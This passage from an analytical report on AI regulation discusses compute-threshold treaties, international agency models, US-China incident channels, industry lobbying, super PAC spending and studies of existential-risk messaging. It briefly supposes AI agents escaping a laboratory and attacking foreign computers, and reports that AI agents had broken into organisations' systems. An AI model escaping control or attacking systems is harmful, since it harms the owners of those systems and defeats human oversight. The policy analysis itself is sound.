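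At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000 in computing power, and one of 10^22 about $7,000. Ten H100 chips could complete the smaller run in a month. The treaty would therefore regulate many university groups and start-ups, which frontier-only laws deliberately leave alone. Scher and colleagues defend the low thresholds by arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect, so that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will be more capable than one trained with the same amount today.

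Verification would begin with intelligence agencies and police finding existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. The coalition would then track every new chip from the factory and monitor how chips were being used, starting with whether they were training a new model or running an existing one. Both big powers would keep their own means of checking, because neither would completely trust a shared agency.

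Counting chips would not be enough if researchers found ways to train better models with less computation. The treaty would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. This may be its most troubling part, because enforcing it would require someone to judge researchers' ideas, which counting chips does not.

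Enforcement would also go beyond the IAEA's. Members would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against countries that did not join, and would disrupt a superintelligence project if they had to.

Scher and colleagues are frank about the costs:

- The world would lose useful AI that nobody was allowed to build.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
- Verification could leak sensitive information.
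- Companies and financial markets would suffer.
- Governments could abuse some of the powers, though the drafters think that the present race creates a larger risk of authoritarian rule.

They also admit that the political will does not exist and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. They offer a version that governments could build up in stages.

OpenAI considered the option of stopping superintelligence in 2023 and rejected it. Its founders wrote that this would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. The drafters accept much of that surveillance. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone will learn to make superintelligence safe in time. An agency that tests models against safety standards is a good idea if people know how to write the standards. Scher and colleagues think that neither companies nor regulators know how,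 and on that view an international agency that inspects AI while development continues would be inspecting the wrong thing.

### Models other than the IAEA

An international agency does not have to inspect anything to be useful. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, set out four bodies with different jobs:

- A commission would build scientific agreement about what AI can do and how dangerous it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
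- A governance organisation would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor whether they did.
- A partnership of governments and companies would give poorer countries access to advanced AI.
- A joint research project would bring leading scientists together to work on safety, with access to the computing power and models they need.

Only the second of these resembles the IAEA. Altman's July forum combines parts of the first three, which helps explain why its powers are vague. A body that analyses risks needs to be independent of governments and companies, but one that distributes access to models needs the cooperation of the companies that own them.

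*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a way for an international organisation to enforce standards without the power to compel compliance. The organisation would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each country had adopted the agreed rules and was enforcing them on its own developers. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. Aviation already works somewhat like this, since countries can bar airlines from a country whose safety oversight falls short.

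This suits AI better than the nuclear model in one respect, because governments would inspect their own companies and foreign inspectors would not need to read anyone's code. It would have less effect on a country that made its own chips and had a large home market. The United States could probably ignore an import ban for some time, and China might be able to as well.

### What governments had done by December 2026

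President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. Altman and Amodei made their appeals to the Security Council the next day. ABC News reported that Trump did not want to stifle growth and intended to keep America's lead over China. His position rules out American membership of any agency with binding powers for now, and such an agency would have little to inspect without the United States.

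His administration was willing to talk to China about accidents. Over the preceding weekend, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address*). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, the two countries agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on risks and benefits. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange by November, and China's State Council confirmed the arrangement in nearly the same words. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* adds that officials had discussed early warnings of potential threats.

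*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The channel does not limit what either country may train. It resembles a less famous part of the IAEA's work, a convention adopted in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention requires governments to notify one another of nuclear accidents whose effects could cross a border. A warning could matter a great deal if a swarm of AI agents escaped from a laboratory and began attacking computers abroad. But the country where the agents escaped would have to notice, and then choose to tell a rival.

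The United Nations has created something like the first body on Ho and colleagues' list. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits once a year. The panel covers only non-military AI and does not tell governments what to do. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections. In September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, at France's request, but neither the Council nor the panel can inspect AI developers.

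### Whether asking for a world agency is a way to avoid national law

The deflection explanation is that a company asks for a world agency because it loses nothing by asking. Governments will take many years to negotiate one, if they ever do, and legislators at home can meanwhile tell themselves that the matter belongs to the UN. Altman's threat to leave Europe over the AI Act, two days after the 2023 essay, fits this explanation well.

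The requests of 2026 also carried little risk for the companies. Altman and Amodei asked for international rules just after the president of the country that would have to lead had refused them, and OpenAI had already said that its standards would not be binding.

But by then OpenAI was not using the world agency as a reason to delay national law. On 9 September Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and argued that the United States needed credible standards at home to lead abroad. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills. One of them, on children's use of companion chatbots, is a broad rule because it regulates a use. The legislature had already passed all four, but the endorsements could still have influenced the governor. Lehane said that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the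 bills and had changed its mind because of the recent jump in capabilities.

The reply to the charge is that risks that cross borders need international agreements, and for catastrophic risk this is right. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between only those two countries might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. A national law also does nothing about a dangerous model that a foreign developer publishes for anyone to download.

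The case for an international agency is not a reason to delay national law. The United States passed its first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, eleven years before the IAEA existed, and the agency's inspectors still depend on accounts that each state requires its own operators to keep. Trager and colleagues' plan also needs national rules first, because otherwise there would be nothing to certify. A company that wants an IAEA for AI should therefore press for inspection at home, and its position on bills like the FRONTIER Act is a better test of its sincerity than a speech at the UN. The argument about borders also does not apply to biased hiring software, since Colorado can protect its job applicants whatever China does.

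## Lobbying, money and experiments as evidence of motive and effect

A company's position on a single bill is hard to interpret, because the company may object to how the bill is drafted or expect another government to act. Surveys, lobbying records and election filings are less tied to the wording of any one bill. Experiments can test a claim critics of frontier rules often make, that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI is already causing.

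### Founders who accept taxes but dislike rules

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports four surveys, including one of more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies and one of campaign donors. The technology entrepreneurs supported redistribution from rich to poor and were globalist, but they opposed government regulation of business. This combination of views is rare among other wealthy Americans, and it isn't libertarian, because libertarians also oppose redistribution.

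Someone with these views could prefer frontier-only rules without any strategic motive. Suppose a founder believes that AI will eliminate many jobs and might also help somebody start a pandemic. She would rather compensate displaced workers through tax-funded wage insurance than let officials restrict how employers use AI. But people who have died can't be compensated, so she makes an exception for models that could help build a weapon. Amodei's June 2026 essay comes close to this position, combining wage insurance and a power to block dangerous models with a concern about regulators slowing down applications of AI.

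This supports the risk-targeting explanation at its weakest point, since someone who fears engineered pandemics may also oppose a law on hiring software because they distrust regulation in general.

The survey evidence has limits, though. Broockman and colleagues finished their manuscript four years before ChatGPT came out, so they could not ask about frontier models. They attribute the pattern partly to values that technology entrepreneurs share, but self-interest may also contribute, since a founder whose company profits from light regulation may come to dislike rules for that reason. Broockman told PsyPost (2018) that elites in other industries still needed study, so it is unclear how unusual the technology industry is.

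A general dislike of regulation also cannot explain why companies disagree or change their positions. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a release, while Meta rejects any review before release, although technology entrepreneurs run both companies. Altman asked for licensing in 2023 and called prior approval disastrous in 2025, and his basic values probably did not change that much in two years. A dislike of regulation may explain why so few AI executives campaign for broad laws, but it explains much less about which narrow rule each of them supports, or when.

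### What lobbying records leave out

The lobbying figures mainly show how much more the industry lobbies than everyone else. Wei and colleagues cite an analysis of US disclosures that found the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and that industry hired 85% of those active in 2023. One of their interviewees said that 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission in 2023 were with industry.

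These counts are weak evidence of motive. A US lobbying report lists the client and the issue but not the position the client took, so a lobbyist who asked for a stricter frontier bill would look the same in the data as one who asked a senator to block it. "Industry" also includes companies that only use AI, which have good reason to care about a hiring law but little reason to care about a compute threshold.

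Interviews can fill part of this gap. Wei and colleagues asked their experts which channels of influence mattered most in US AI policy. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information in 9. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time, though a fifth expected them to become so.

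Several of the examples are relevant to the choice between narrow and broad rules. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies keep attention on text and image generation, so policing, military and surveillance uses are ignored. When someone raises those uses, the researcher said, companies reply that the problem has nothing to do with them. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know much more than legislators do. They would therefore prefer a debate about how to count FLOP to one about whether an employer should use AI to reject applicants.

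The interviews show what informed people believed in January and February 2024, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of influence. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting do not show that it works better than advocacy, since it may just be easier to notice. Most of the experts thought that industry had not yet captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about industry's influence.

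### Evidence that companies submit in public

When a US federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite written comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used such comments to test the common fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information nobody else can match. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related requests from 10 agencies and used language models to extract every source the commenters cited.

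Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. For a comment of typical length, the estimates imply about four citations from a business and more than nine from a university or civil society group. University commenters cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did.

About half of business comments cited work by the commenter's own organization, and the difference from other groups was not statistically significant. Thirty-eight commenters, including 10 businesses and 13 civil society organizations, made more than half of all such citations.

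Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. They add that citing so little evidence is inconsistent with the industry's calls for evidence-based policymaking, and suspect that those calls may be a way to delay regulation. That suspicion goes beyond their data, because they did not examine what commenters used their citations for, and a developer that reports its own test results may tell an agency more than one that cites ten papers.

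The business category also covers all kinds of companies, so the result does not distinguish Anthropic from a bank that uses a chatbot. The researchers excluded more than 10,000 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They could not measure the effect on regulators because many of the requests have not led to a rule. Earlier research they review found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final federal rules. More recently, Alexander Love examined 854 rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change in the binding text.

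If companies use their information advantage, they probably do so mainly in private meetings, testimony and the media. The documents TIME obtained about OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels were valuable because they recorded requests that the company had not made in public.

### Two election networks and one New York primary

Election spending is better evidence than a policy paper of what donors want, because it costs real money. In the 2026 midterm elections, AI money went mainly through two networks of super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

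The political network Leading the Future supports light regulation of AI. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that the network's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that their contributions total tens of millions of dollars. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June that the network had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races.

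On the other side, Public First Action funds a network of super PACs that support candidates who favour AI safety rules. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* describes it as at least partly funded by Anthropic, which announced a $20 million donation in February 2026.

The two sides opposed each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future attacked him, and groups partly funded by Anthropic defended him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had pledged another $3.5 million to help Bores.

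| AI-related spending | Against Bores, or for lighter regulation | For Bores, or for safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| New York primary, final count | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |
| All 2026 races to late June | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |

The New York figures come from federal filings summarised in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, and the national figures come from Fortune (2026). The totals depend on which groups one counts. The Intercept attributed $21.3 million of the New York spending to the two main networks, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The $27.4 million total probably also includes separate groups such as Larsen's.

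Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June, by 35% to 39.1%.

#### What the spending says about "the industry"

Groups linked to one AI company and its investors spent more than twice as much for Bores as their opponents spent against him, which is evidence against the claim that "the industry" wants weak AI regulation. Leading the Future is evidence against the claim that the industry wants regulation in order to shut out competitors. Both claims can be true of particular donors, but neither describes AI companies as a group.

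Anthropic's spending is stronger evidence of its motives than its endorsement of SB 53, which required little the company was not already doing. Anthropic paid to help a politician who had made frontier developers, including Anthropic, follow binding rules, which is what risk targeting predicts. Entrenchment would also predict this spending if the rules hurt rivals more than Anthropic, but the RAISE Act applies to OpenAI and Google in much the same way, and all three companies already published safety frameworks. Larsen's motives are harder to judge because he has a financial stake in Anthropic's success.

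Leading the Future, a group funded by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the Associated Press that it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. OpenAI had made the same argument against SB 1047. But in early June the company published a plan in which states would pass frontier laws first and Congress would build on them. That same month, Leading the Future was trying to defeat the legislator who wrote one such state law.

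This fits deflection, because the donors were opposing an existing narrow rule while OpenAI asked for a federal rule that did not exist. But Brockman made the donations, not OpenAI, and an executive's politics can differ from his employer's. Brown and colleagues describe Brockman as a major Trump donor, so he may have given for reasons that had little to do with the RAISE Act.

Bores was known for a frontier law, so his race is weak evidence of what either side would have spent on the sponsor of a broad AI law like Colorado's.

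#### Whether the money worked

Bores had warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. A super PAC can have that effect without winning many races, as long as politicians believe it might target them next. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues made a similar point about Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund candidates who shared its views on technology. The expert said many elected officials took the promise as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI.

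Fortune wrote that AI companies had got very little in return across 35 elections. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Fortune it was too early to call any of the strategies a complete success or failure. The attacks' effect on Bores is also hard to judge. In March, after nearly $2 million in negative advertising, a poll from Public First Action had him leading with 20%, while Leading the Future's own polling had him at about 11%. Both groups had an interest in what the polls showed. Bores said later that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

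A month after Bores lost, six members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, so fear of the super PACs did not stop every sponsor. But the bill would replace state frontier laws with federal ones, which is closer to what Leading the Future says it wants, so its sponsors probably took less risk than Bores did.

Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and still held $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny. Just 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to competitive general-election races. The primary usually decides who represents a safe district, so a donor who wants a friendly legislator may get more for the money by spending there. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, so election filings are an incomplete record of this spending. A watchdog group alleges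 that the practice breaks disclosure rules.

### Whether talk of extinction lowers concern about present harms

Critics often argue that warnings about existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) distract people from discrimination, misinformation and job losses. If they are right, a company could weaken demand for broad AI law just by talking about superintelligence, whether or not it meant to.

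Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The researchers then asked how concerned participants were about different risks.

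Headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Participants were already much more worried about present harms than about existential risk. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. The sample was large, and random assignment means that the headlines, rather than some difference between the groups, caused the rise in concern about catastrophe. However, reading a few headlines is very different from hearing the same message from famous executives for three years. People can also say they are worried about two things without choosing between them, so stated concern may not show what they would give up if they had to choose.

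Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, looked at public debate over a longer period. They searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 for opinion articles and found 74 that were really about AI. Three academics divided the articles among themselves and coded each by whether its main argument concerned short-term risks, long-term risks or neither. From 2022 onwards, writers put more emphasis on short-term risks, even as warnings about extinction became prominent internationally.

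The Swedish study cannot show what caused the change, and its sample of 74 articles over many years is small. Academics wrote 31 of the articles and politicians wrote 14, so the study is better evidence about academics than about politicians.

### Whether it diverts legislators

Neither study settles whether frontier proposals divert lawmakers. Voters can worry about many problems at once, but a committee has a small staff and can hold only so many hearings. A legislator may care about biased hiring software and still spend the session negotiating a frontier bill because that bill is more likely to pass. Public concern about discrimination could stay as high as Hoes and Gilardi found even as a bill on hiring software died in committee.

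A direct test would repeat their experiment with legislators and ask them to rank bills. Such a survey is feasible, since Schiff's study of partisanship in AI policy used answers from 129 state legislators in 44 states, though it examined polarisation and not distraction. The available evidence on legislators' attention is less direct and comes from hearings and bill counts.

#### Hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held on AI in 2023 and 2024, including the one where Altman proposed a licence. Leach grouped the testimony by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators took up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must build it to protect American values. Leach argues that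 these ideas pushed present harms aside.

If Leach is right, senators were distracted, but mostly by promises. Altman hoped AI would one day help with climate change and cancer, but said current systems could not yet do so. Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. Blumenthal also used the belief that AI is inevitable to dismiss a pause in development, which worked against strict frontier rules.

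The hearings fit poorly with a strong version of the distraction claim, because two of the six were about journalism and election deepfakes, which are both present problems. Leach also chose which quotations best represented each theme, and someone else could probably find quotations showing that senators cared about present harms. Leach did not compare these hearings with others or trace their effect on legislation.

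Later hearings also covered a mix of concerns. At a House session in April 2026, members asked about sexual deepfakes, federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, and AI's energy use, as well as existential fears, Newsday reported. By September, autonomous cyberattacks were driving much of Congress's interest in AI, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Congress's attention had therefore moved towards the dangers that frontier rules address, but by then AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, which gave legislators a better reason for the shift than company warnings.

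#### Bills

Frontier safety does not dominate state legislation. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found more than 1,000 AI bills in that year's sessions. The most common theme was governments' own use of AI, with 223 bills, followed by consumer protection. The think tank AEI counted 91 bills on transparency and labelling, and listed child safety and biometrics, including deepfakes, among the top five themes.

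Introducing a bill takes little effort, though, and most bills fail. New York led in introducing transparency and labelling bills but enacted few of them. Counting bills also gives a minor labelling rule the same weight as a law like Colorado's. If frontier proposals displaced only the most demanding broad laws, the total number of bills might not change.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. Part of its evidence is that Governor Newsom signed several California bills on current problems such as deepfakes during the debate about existential risk. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that same month, so California had no new frontier law that could have made legislators feel they had finished with AI. The state's bill on discriminatory AI also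 failed that year.

California after 2025 is a better test because SB 53 was by then in force. In 2026 the legislature still passed the bill on children's use of companion chatbots, so the frontier law evidently did not end legislators' interest in other harms. However, one year in one state cannot show what would have happened without SB 53, and a bill to protect children is much easier to pass than one that regulates hiring.
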